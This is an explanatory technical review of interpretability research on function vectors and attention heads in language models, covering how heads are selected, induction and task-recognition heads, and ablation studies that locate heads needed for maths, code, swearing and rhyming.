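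| Vector | Sentence, with $x$ as the query | Without vector (%) | With vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The word "$x$", means | 1.5 | 55.2 |
| Antonym | The word $x$ can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4 | 52.7 |
| English to French | The word "$x$", means | 0.0 | 51.2 |
| Past tense | When I think of $x$, I usually | 0.7 | 16.1 |
| Capital | If you ever travel to $x$, you have to visit | 23.2 | 70.4 |

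The low scores without the vector are expected, because nothing in these sentences indicates that the answer should be an antonym or a translation. The vector can even override the sentence. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with "correct". With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes continued in French after translating the word, even though the task was to translate a single word.

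This is good evidence that the vector isn't tied to one layout, but different layouts can still produce different vectors. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that two vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

### Choosing heads with gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every head and every prompt, and it tests each head alone, so it misses pairs of heads that only have an effect together. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the patching search with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a gradient-based method. LRP starts from the model's score for the right answer and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. One forward pass and one backward pass give every attention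 weight a share of the score, called its relevance.

Their prompts contain written instructions instead of examples, such as "Predict the country of the capital city". For each instruction they picked out by hand the few words that define the task, here "country". A head scores highly if its attention from the last token $S$ to those words contributed to the right answer $y$:

$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\left(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\right)$$

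Here $J$ is the set of positions of the defining words, $A^h_{S,j}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from the last token to position $j$, and $R$ is the relevance of that weight. For comparison, Pham and colleagues also ranked the heads by AIE, using as the replacement for the instruction unrelated text to which the model assigned about the same probability.

The comparison used 20 heads from each method and covered 47 tasks on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. On all three models, the LRP heads gave more accurate vectors than the patching heads, by up to 19.4 percentage points. LRP was about 500 times faster than patching on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, it processed 1,308 samples a minute on one graphics card, compared with 1.6 for patching.

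LRP's accuracy advantage depended on using one set of heads for all tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose a separate set for each task, patching did about as well as LRP. This suggests that the problem was averaging the scores over tasks, not patching itself. With shared heads on Llama-3.2-3B, only the LRP heads worked meaningfully for capitalisation and translation. If those tasks depend on heads that most other tasks don't use, averaging would rank those heads lower.

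LRP also has a practical disadvantage, because someone has to decide which words define the task, and a few-shot prompt contains no such words. One could perhaps use the answers in the examples instead, but Pham and colleagues didn't test this.

They also looked at the 41 antonym questions that their best method got wrong. In 17 cases the model had given another reasonable antonym, such as "bad" instead of "evil" for "goodness". In nine more it had produced a fragment, such as "un-", that could well have become one. Counting these 26 answers as correct raised accuracy to 96%. Other studies that accept only one answer word probably underestimate their vectors' accuracy for the same reason.

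### One injection or many

A function vector is the sum of average outputs from heads at different depths, and it is added to the model at a single layer. In GPT-J, for example, one of the ten heads is in layer 24, but its average output is added at layer 9 with the rest. The layers in between then process a signal they would normally never receive.

Pham and colleagues avoided this by putting each head's average back at that head's own place in the model, which also removes the need to search for the best layer. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points, and it helped on all three models whichever way they chose the heads.

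Todd and colleagues had tried much the same thing on GPT-J and found little difference. Adding the averages at their own layers matched the single vector on most of the six tasks, but did worse on French and better on past tenses. The newer result seems more relevant to current models, and a test on Gemma-2-2B supports it. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella tested another way of choosing heads and found that injecting the heads separately gave an average accuracy of 57%, against 44% for the single sum.

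### Choosing heads by how unusual their output is

Head B in the toy example has a large output that does nothing for the task. Suppose that B writes roughly (5, −4) at every arrow in any text. Then its output on antonym prompts is not at all unusual, and one can rule it out without patching anything. Adler and colleagues turn this into a ranking. They estimate from a body of ordinary text what each head would be expected to write at the token that ends the prompt (a colon, in their experiments), and subtract this from the head's average output on the task:

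$$r_{\ell j} = \bar{a}^t_{\ell j} - \hat{a}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\hat{a}_{\ell j}$ is the expected output. The method keeps the ten heads with the longest $r_{\ell j}$. It needs only one run per task prompt and the statistics from ordinary text, without shuffled prompts or patching. For GPT-J, 241 colons from web pages were enough.

The difference $r_{\ell j}$ can also replace the raw average when one builds the vector. This gives four combinations, and Adler and colleagues tested all of them on six tasks. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of zero-shot questions answered correctly was:

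| Task | Heads by AIE, raw average | Heads by AIE, difference | Heads by deviation, raw average | Heads by deviation, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

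The better way of choosing heads depends on the task. Choosing by deviation fails completely on capitals and currencies, where AIE does well or at least passably, but AIE nearly fails on French. Subtracting the expected output while keeping the AIE heads gives the clearest improvement, raising the average over the six tasks from 0.38 to 0.58. With the heads chosen by deviation, subtraction makes the results slightly worse.

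It is not clear why AIE does so badly on some of these tasks. Adler and colleagues point out that AIE has little to measure when the model can already guess the answer from a shuffled prompt. The right answer had an average probability of 0.35 on shuffled antonym prompts and 0.28 on currency. But on French, where AIE did worst, the probability was only 0.04, so this can't be the main reason.

On GPT-J, vectors from the heads chosen by deviation and vectors from Todd's ten heads had statistically indistinguishable accuracy on the three tasks tested. The two sets shared between four and seven heads, depending on the task. Vectors from ten random heads scored at most 1%. Adler and colleagues also reran the AIE procedure separately for antonyms, capitals and past tenses, and each time recovered seven or eight of Todd's ten heads. So the original ranking is reproducible, and in GPT-J much the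 same heads serve different tasks.

In the newer models, different methods often find different heads. On Gemma-2-2B, the AIE and deviation rankings shared only two or three heads out of ten, with the AIE heads in layers 12–15 and the deviation heads mostly in layers 6–9. Pham's AIE and LRP sets were also mostly different. Since quite different sets can produce vectors that work, a list of function-vector heads is best read as one group that is enough to trigger the task, not as the place where the model keeps it.

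Ranking heads by the size of a deviation also ignores its sign, so it can include heads that lower the right answer's probability. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports an experiment on three Pythia models, with candidate heads chosen for their sensitivity to the answers in the examples. Some of these heads supported the right answer and others worked against it, and the two groups kept their opposite effects when the experimenters moved from one family of rules to another. AIE can be negative, so ranking by AIE should at least exclude heads whose average output lowers the right answer's probability.

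### Reliability across models

Todd and colleagues tested five models from three families. Da Silva and colleagues ran the same procedure much more widely, in the study that also tested Hendel's task vectors, with models from 14 families in all. For each combination of model and task, they compared the best accuracy with a vector to the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of combinations that reached each level:

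| Method | At least 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Hendel's task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With settings close to the original ones, a function vector recovered at least half of the few-shot accuracy in fewer than half of the cases. Results improved a great deal when Da Silva and colleagues tuned the layer, the number of heads (from 2 to 1,024) and the strength of the vector (from 0.5 to 64 times its normal length).

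The tuned figures are optimistic, however. A model with 32 layers has up to 2,048 combinations of settings, and the table reports the best score among them on only 50 word pairs per task, so some of those scores will be due to luck. The comparison is also unfair to Hendel's vectors, which had only the layer to tune.

These results cast the most doubt on the original account of how many heads are needed. On naming capitals, the function vector had no effect on Mistral-v0.3 7B until it included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translation out of English generally needed 64 to 128 heads. Translation into English, antonyms, past tenses and capitals mostly worked with fewer, though Mistral was an exception.

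Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that a small set of heads doesn't always carry the task. That may be right, but a poor ranking would produce the same pattern. If the useful heads are ranked low, the vector has to include many useless heads to include them. Pham's results make this plausible, since 20 heads chosen by LRP could trigger translation on a model where 20 heads chosen by AIE could not. The two studies differ in models, prompts and injection method, so this doesn't settle the question. Running LRP on Mistral would test the explanation directly.

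Instruction tuning and similar training weakened Hendel's vectors, but function vectors worked better on average in the further-trained models than in the base versions, especially with many heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may spread access to task information over more heads.

### Relations between objects in pictures

The procedure can also be applied to examples that include images. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, used it on two models that take images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each prompt shows four pictures and, for each one, names an object and a second object that stands in some relation to it, such as being above it. The model then sees a fifth picture with one object named, and has to name the object that stands in the same relation to it. To make an uninformative prompt, Fu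 and colleagues chose the four answers so that each picture illustrated a different relation: above, below, left of and right of.

They scored the heads by AIE as before, but picked a separate set for each relation. Adding the resulting vectors improved zero-shot accuracy both on artificial scenes and on photographs with relations such as "carrying" and "riding". So a small set of heads can pass on information about a visual relation too, at least in these two models.

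The examples themselves helped much less than in the text experiments. Four examples raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the artificial scenes only from 19.5% to 26.8%, and OpenFlamingo's from 4.8% to 9.7%. Todd and colleagues had left out tasks that a model couldn't do from examples, because a vector extracted from failed attempts may contain little information about the task. Matching few-shot accuracy is also an undemanding test when that accuracy is below 30%.

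When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the vectors on a modest number of labelled images, keeping the model's weights fixed, the vectors did much better and clearly beat the examples. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, found that fine-tuning also helps in text, where about 20 word pairs were enough to improve on the original vector at completing word relations. That is far fewer than the 240 pairs Yang and colleagues used to train an antonym vector, perhaps because a function vector is already a good starting point.

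## How those heads turn examples into a task signal

Patching identifies heads by the effect their output has in another prompt, but it doesn't show how they produce that output. At the last arrow of the antonym prompt, a head has to take information from "cold" and "small" that helps the model predict "dirty", which isn't in the prompt.

### Copying heads and function-vector heads

The oldest explanation is that the heads copy. Elhage and colleagues found *induction heads* in small models, where they continue repeated text in three steps. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

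1. In an early layer, a head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "sat" now contains the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to positions that record "cat" as the preceding token, which leads it to "sat".
3. Its output makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, including in large models. But plain copying gives the wrong answer to the antonym prompt. An induction head at the last arrow would attend to "cold" and "small", which followed the earlier arrows, and make those two words more likely.

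Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they showed each model 50 random tokens $r_1 \ldots r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1 \ldots r'_{50}$. They then added up the attention that the head paid from each repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence:

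$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They divided this by the head's total attention to get a number between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 sequences. The function-vector score was the average indirect effect, as in Todd's work. They took 37 of Todd's tasks, used 26 to score the heads, and kept the other 11 for testing along with eight new tasks, for a total of 19 test tasks.

Few heads scored highly on both measures. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so ablating the top induction heads also removes some heads with high function-vector scores. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector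 heads, and then did the reverse. They ablated 1–20% of all heads, replacing each one's output with its average.

They measured few-shot accuracy and also how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is the measure Olsson and colleagues had used.

| Model size | Which heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy | Which mattered more for the 500th-token advantage |
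|---|---|---|
| 70 million | About equal | Neither mattered much more than random heads |
| Up to 1 billion | Function-vector heads, increasingly with size | Induction heads, from about 345 million |
| Over 1 billion | Function-vector heads; induction heads mattered about as little as random ones | Induction heads, by a shrinking margin |

Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper thus comes from using "in-context learning" for two different measurements.

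The accuracy comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because their score measures how much a head helps produce the right answer in a few-shot prompt, while the induction score only measures an attention pattern on random tokens. Using separate test tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The more informative result is that, in the larger models, ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place.

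In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models they had trained at the 3-billion-parameter scale. One was an ordinary model, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers, and one applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the 500th-token advantage. But on both measures, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. The ranking of the two kinds of head on each measure therefore seems robust, although the size of the gap depends on how a model was built.

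Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training. In all seven, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, so the early gains can't have depended on strong function-vector heads.

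Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may do several jobs at once, including induction, and their induction scores may fall as their attention spreads over more uses. But then ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores should do less damage, and it still did a lot. One could test the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

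### Copying a word's meaning

Tests with random tokens can only reveal heads that copy token by token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy the meaning of a whole word. When they ablated the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms and antonyms. Ablating the concept induction heads damaged those three tasks but left verbatim copying intact. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore applies only to heads that copy tokens.

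Feucht and colleagues also showed that concept heads affect the content of the model's answer, while function-vector heads affect the task it performs. When they moved the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model translated the German word into English.

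Unlike Quirke's patch of a single head, this patch changed a task that the receiving prompt had already specified. But it moved the outputs of several heads together, and changing the output language may be easier than changing an arithmetic operation. The two roles also sometimes belong to the same head. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the same head scored highest for concept copying and for function vectors.

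### Adding up the examples

Todd's function vectors are averages over many prompts, so they don't show what each example contributes. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, presented at ICML 2026, Entang Wang and colleagues instead summed the outputs of the function-vector heads on one prompt at a time. Call the result $v_{\text{FV}}$. They then blocked the last token's attention to all the examples except example $i$ and summed the same heads' outputs again, which gave a vector $v_i$ for that example. Finally, they tested whether the full vector is a weighted sum of the single-example vectors:

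$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ were the same for all prompts in a batch, so the fit could not adjust them to each prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, with three, five or ten examples, the predicted and actual vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The mean $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fit explains, was at least 0.875.

The fit shows that hiding all but one example mostly doesn't change what the head takes from the one that remains. This doesn't follow just from the fact that a head's output is always a weighted sum of value vectors, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt.

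A better reason for caution is that examples of the same task produce similar vectors. When Wang and colleagues replaced each prompt's $v_i$ with vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine was still often 0.80–0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70–0.80. Most of the fit therefore comes from what all examples of a task share rather than from the particular examples in a prompt.

The weighted sum also works as a function vector. In a small check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models, adding it to zero-shot prompts gave 82–112% of the full vector's accuracy.

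Clearer examples get more weight. In a past-tense task, "make → made" shows what to do, while "let → let" could equally mean "repeat the word". The table gives the weights for five-example prompts of this kind on Gemma-2-2B. In the "isolated" runs, Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the examples, so the model processed each one independently.

| Position | Example | Weight, isolated | Weight, normal run |
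|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Clear | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 | Ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | Clear | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Ambiguous | 0.35 | −0.01 |

In the isolated runs, the last example had the largest weight even though it was ambiguous, while in the normal runs the two clear examples dominated. The heads' attention also shifted toward clear examples. In prompts with ten examples, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32% of the attention to examples in isolated runs, close to the 30% of an even split, and 61% in normal runs.

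Seeing the other examples could help in two ways. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and the value vectors supply the content. The other examples could therefore change where the head attends or what it finds there. To separate the effects, Wang and colleagues took queries and keys from one kind of run and values from the other. Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy of the resulting function vector, where $a$ is the source of the queries and keys, $b$ is the source of the values, 0 means an isolated run and 1 a normal run. The average gain from better attention is then

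$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\right]$$

On ambiguous tasks, $\phi_{QK}$ was at least 0.05 in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design, while the equivalent gain from better values reached 0.05 in only 56. This suggests that clear examples have more influence mainly because the heads attend to them more. On ordinary tasks, neither gain reached 0.05 in more than half of the combinations.

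Contributions also add up across heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, with prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Several heads each write part of the extra "+1" at the equals sign, and the function $x + 1$ becomes recognisable only in the sum of their effects.

### Recognising the task and choosing the answer

If the examples label film reviews as "positive" or "negative", the model has to work out that the answer is one of those two words, and then choose between them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) attributes these steps to different heads. Its two measures for heads both build on *direct logit attribution*, which multiplies a head's output by the model's output layer to see how much that head directly raises or lowers each word's score.

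Let $u_y$ be the output layer's vector for word $y$, so that a head with output $a$ adds $a \cdot u_y$ to that word's score. The vectors for the possible labels span a small subspace, and $P$ projects onto it. The score for *task recognition* is the length of the part of the output that lies in this subspace:

$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert$$

The score for *task learning* measures how far that part favors the right label $y^*$ over the wrong labels $y'$:

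$$\text{TL} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

A toy model has three-dimensional vectors, where "positive" is (1, 0, 0), "negative" is (0, 1, 0) and "the" is (0, 0, 1). The right answer is "positive", and the residual stream starts at (1, 1, 4). In the table, alignment is the cosine of the angle between the stream and the plane that contains the two label vectors.

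| Step | Score of "positive" | Score of "negative" | Score of "the" | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Recognition head adds (4, 4, 0) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Learning head adds (1, −1, 0) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 |

The recognition head moves the stream towards the label plane, which puts both labels ahead of "the". The learning head rotates the stream within the plane towards "positive" and hardly changes its alignment with the plane.

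Yang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. They added the outputs of the top 3% of each kind of head to an earlier state of the residual stream. The recognition heads' outputs increased that state's alignment with the label subspace. The learning heads' outputs increased the gap between the right and wrong labels, but not the alignment.

This geometric test is not fully independent of how the heads were chosen. Once a head's output is projected onto the label subspace, its learning score is the cosine between the projected output and the direction from the wrong labels to the right one, multiplied by that direction's length. Heads with high scores therefore point in that direction almost by definition. Recognition heads were likewise chosen for having a large component in the label subspace, so it is unsurprising that they move the stream towards it.

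The ablations are better evidence that the two functions are separate. Across seven classification datasets, ablating the top recognition heads cut the share of answers that were one of the possible labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, which leaves the labels visible but hides the rule for assigning them, ablating learning heads made almost no difference.

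In another experiment, ablating the recognition heads had little effect when arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1" replaced the original labels. This fits less well with the heads' similarity across datasets, which suggests that they recognise possible answers in general. Perhaps different heads handle arbitrary labels, or the selected heads respond more to particular label words than to the presence of a set of labels.

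Vectors built from recognition heads raised zero-shot accuracy to few-shot levels, while vectors from learning heads helped less. Summing over prompts may partly explain the difference. A learning head pushes towards "positive" on some reviews and "negative" on others, so its pushes cancel out in the sum, while a recognition head's push towards both labels remains. Learning heads gave better vectors when the task was to write a review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed list of answers.

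Other heads must still turn the task signal into an answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a test on Gemma-2-2B with patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Adding a function vector raised zero-shot accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. With the vector still added, switching off nine later "retrieval" heads reduced accuracy to 13%. For the pattern ABB, switching them off reduced it from 89% to 29%. The vector can apparently supply the rule, but the model needs the retrieval heads to fetch the item that the rule calls for. This fits Todd's finding that function vectors barely work when added in the last layers.

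### Heads that push against the right answer

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang calls heads that support the right answer "writers" and heads that work against it "cancellers". Each prompt contains four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is greater than 7", and then a new pair to label. Wang shortlisted heads with direct logit attribution, then tested each one by changing the hidden rule while keeping the new pair the same.

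Wang then ablated each group on 500 new prompts, for two families of rules and three Pythia models. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and removing the writers lowered it in all six, by 0.6 to 23.4 points. On one rule family, removing the writers from Pythia-410M reduced the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, so someone who ablated only the whole set would have concluded that these heads were irrelevant.

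The accuracy gains are less convincing than the changes in log-probability. The models started at only 55–61% on a task where guessing gives about 50%. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, removing the cancellers no longer helped in every setting, and removing the writers raised accuracy on one rule family. The log-probabilities still moved in the expected directions.

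Whether a head acts as a writer or a canceller depends on the task. The cancellers from one rule family supported the right answer on antonyms, where ablating them lowered that answer's score by 1.56. On capitals, the same group still worked against the right answer.

Wang didn't select heads by average indirect effect, so it isn't known how many of Todd's function-vector heads are cancellers on some task. Todd's ranking favors heads with a positive average effect, but even these can do harm on individual tasks. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, is riskier. On one rule family, the 20 heads with the largest effects in either direction included 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers. The selected heads therefore may not form a single mechanism, even if their summed outputs make a useful vector.

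### Several names for some of the same heads

The categories come from different tests:

| Name | What qualifies a head | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Token induction head | It attends to what followed an earlier copy of the current token | Repeated random tokens |
| Concept induction head | Patching in its output makes a later part of a copied word more likely | Repeated text containing a multi-token word |
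| Function-vector head | Patching in its average output restores the right answer | Few-shot prompts with shuffled answers |
| Task recognition head | Its output has a large component in the label subspace | Classification prompts |
| Task learning head | That component favors the right label | Classification prompts |
| Writer or canceller | Its direct effect supports or suppresses the right label | Number pairs with a hidden rule |

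A head can pass several of these tests. In Yang and colleagues' study, the top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for task recognition but only around the top 50% for task learning. The overlap with task recognition makes sense in classification, because the labels recur in the prompt and a head that copies earlier labels will raise the scores of the possible answers. Such a head is an induction head because of how it attends and a recognition head because of what its output does. The same heads could also qualify as lexical task heads, whose outputs correspond to words for the task.

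The studies broadly agree that models represent the kind of answer partly separately from the particular answer. Patching function-vector heads changed the output language but not the word's meaning, ablating recognition heads and learning heads caused different errors, and a function vector for ABA needed retrieval heads to produce the item. Across the studies, function-vector heads and recognition heads both tend to be in deeper layers than token induction heads.

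Two studies disagree about how much induction heads matter. Yang and colleagues found that ablating these heads greatly reduced accuracy, mostly because the model's answers were no longer among the labels. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating them had almost no effect in larger models when they left the function-vector heads intact. Yang and colleagues say the earlier study found a strong overlap between the two kinds of head, but it reported that their scores were correlated and that the highest-scoring heads of each kind overlapped little or not at all.

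The tasks may explain much of the difference. Copying a label is useful in classification, but Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from Todd's collection. It includes many tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt, such as antonyms and capitals. The controls matter too, since ablating induction heads without sparing function-vector heads also noticeably reduced performance in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments. Repeating the classification ablations with the top function-vector heads left in place would show whether copying labels matters independently of those heads.

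## Finding the heads a broad capability depends on

An antonym is a single word, so researchers can patch a head's output at one arrow and measure the probability of that word. This doesn't work for a school maths problem, because the model writes several lines of working before it reaches a number, each step may need a different operation, and there is no single position where a patch could supply "mathematics". Researchers who study broad capabilities therefore usually remove heads for the whole run and count how many benchmark questions the model still gets right. They are looking for heads that the model needs, and it doesn't necessarily need its function-vector heads.

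### Removing many heads at once

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, the importance of a head $h$ for a task $T$ is the accuracy that a model $M$ loses without it:

$$\Delta_h T = \text{Acc}_T(M) - \text{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

The obvious search measures this for every head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the search takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 evaluations, each of which runs the model on a set of test questions. A greedy search removes the most important head, retests the remaining ones, and repeats. Finding five heads this way takes 5,110 evaluations, slightly fewer than 5 × 1,024 because each round has one head fewer to test.

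Bair and colleagues instead remove a random group of heads in each evaluation and work out the individual effects afterwards. They borrow the idea from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. With $m$ evaluations and $N$ heads, they write

$$y = \Phi x + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the measured accuracies. $\Phi$ is a table of zeros and ones, with $\Phi_{ij} = 1$ if evaluation $i$ removes head $j$. The unknown $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from removing head $j$, and $\epsilon$ is everything the other terms leave out, including interactions between heads.

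Take a toy model with six heads that normally scores 80%:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% |
| C, D, E | 50% |
| A, D, F | 80% |
| B, E, F | 80% |

Four measurements can't determine six unknowns. Perhaps removing C costs 30 points and the other heads do nothing. But the numbers fit equally well if C does nothing, removing A, B, D or E costs 15 points each, and removing F adds 30. The Lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with few non-zero entries, chooses between them:

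$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2m} \lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data, where $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy. The second term penalises the sum of the absolute effects, which is 30 for the first explanation and 90 for the second, so the Lasso selects the first explanation. Bair and colleagues keep the five heads with the most negative effects.

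The method assumes sparsity and additivity. *Sparsity* means that only a few heads matter much to the task. *Additivity* means that removing several heads lowers performance by roughly the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. If both hold, finding $k$ important heads out of $N$ takes a number of evaluations that grows roughly as $k \log(N/k)$, instead of in proportion to $N$. For five heads out of 1,024, $k \log(N/k)$ is about 27, though this leaves out a constant factor. Bair and colleagues use the theory only as informal motivation.

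The maths search on Llama-3.1-8B used 100 evaluations, each with 2% of the heads (about 20) removed, so each head was removed only about twice. Balancing the groups ensured that no head was left out by chance, and it worked better than choosing each group independently. Removing too many heads at once would have damaged the model so badly that every evaluation looked the same.

The table compares the searches on Llama-3.1-8B by the points lost on each task after removing the five heads that each one found:

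| Task | Greedy (5,120 evaluations) | Single pass (1,024) | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 evaluations) |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100) |

On maths, the new method matched a full single pass with a tenth as many evaluations, and about a fiftieth as many as the greedy search used. The greedy search still found the most damaging set of heads for every task, by a wide margin for rhyming.

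These counts leave out the evaluations needed to choose the settings. The recommended starting grid combines 100, 200 and 300 evaluations with three removal rates, so running every combination separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the single pass. The method does save evaluations for someone who already knows roughly which settings work. The best settings were fairly similar across models, at 100 or 200 evaluations with 1–5% of heads removed.

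### Mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming

Bair and colleagues ran the search on six instruction-tuned models. The table gives the average number of points lost after removing five heads:

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
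| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

The paper's "up to 60%" figure comes from Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 82.6% to 22.1%. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 6 points on GSM8K and by less than 3 on every other benchmark. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so most of the damage doesn't come from feeding the model an unnatural zero.

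The swearing result is the hardest to interpret. The test counts the profanities in answers to 12 prompts, such as a request for words to filter out of blog comments, and compares the total with the intact model's. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single head lowered the count by about 82%. But a model that refuses to answer, or writes the words with asterisks, gets the same low score as one that has lost the ability to produce them. The head could affect whether the model complies with the request and have little to do with swearing itself.

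Bair and colleagues checked for damage to other capabilities by averaging accuracy over four benchmarks: HellaSwag (plausible continuations), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU. The average fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, but accuracy on a single benchmark could fall further. Removing the code heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 80.4% to 71.3%, and removing the rhyming heads lowered it to 70.5%.

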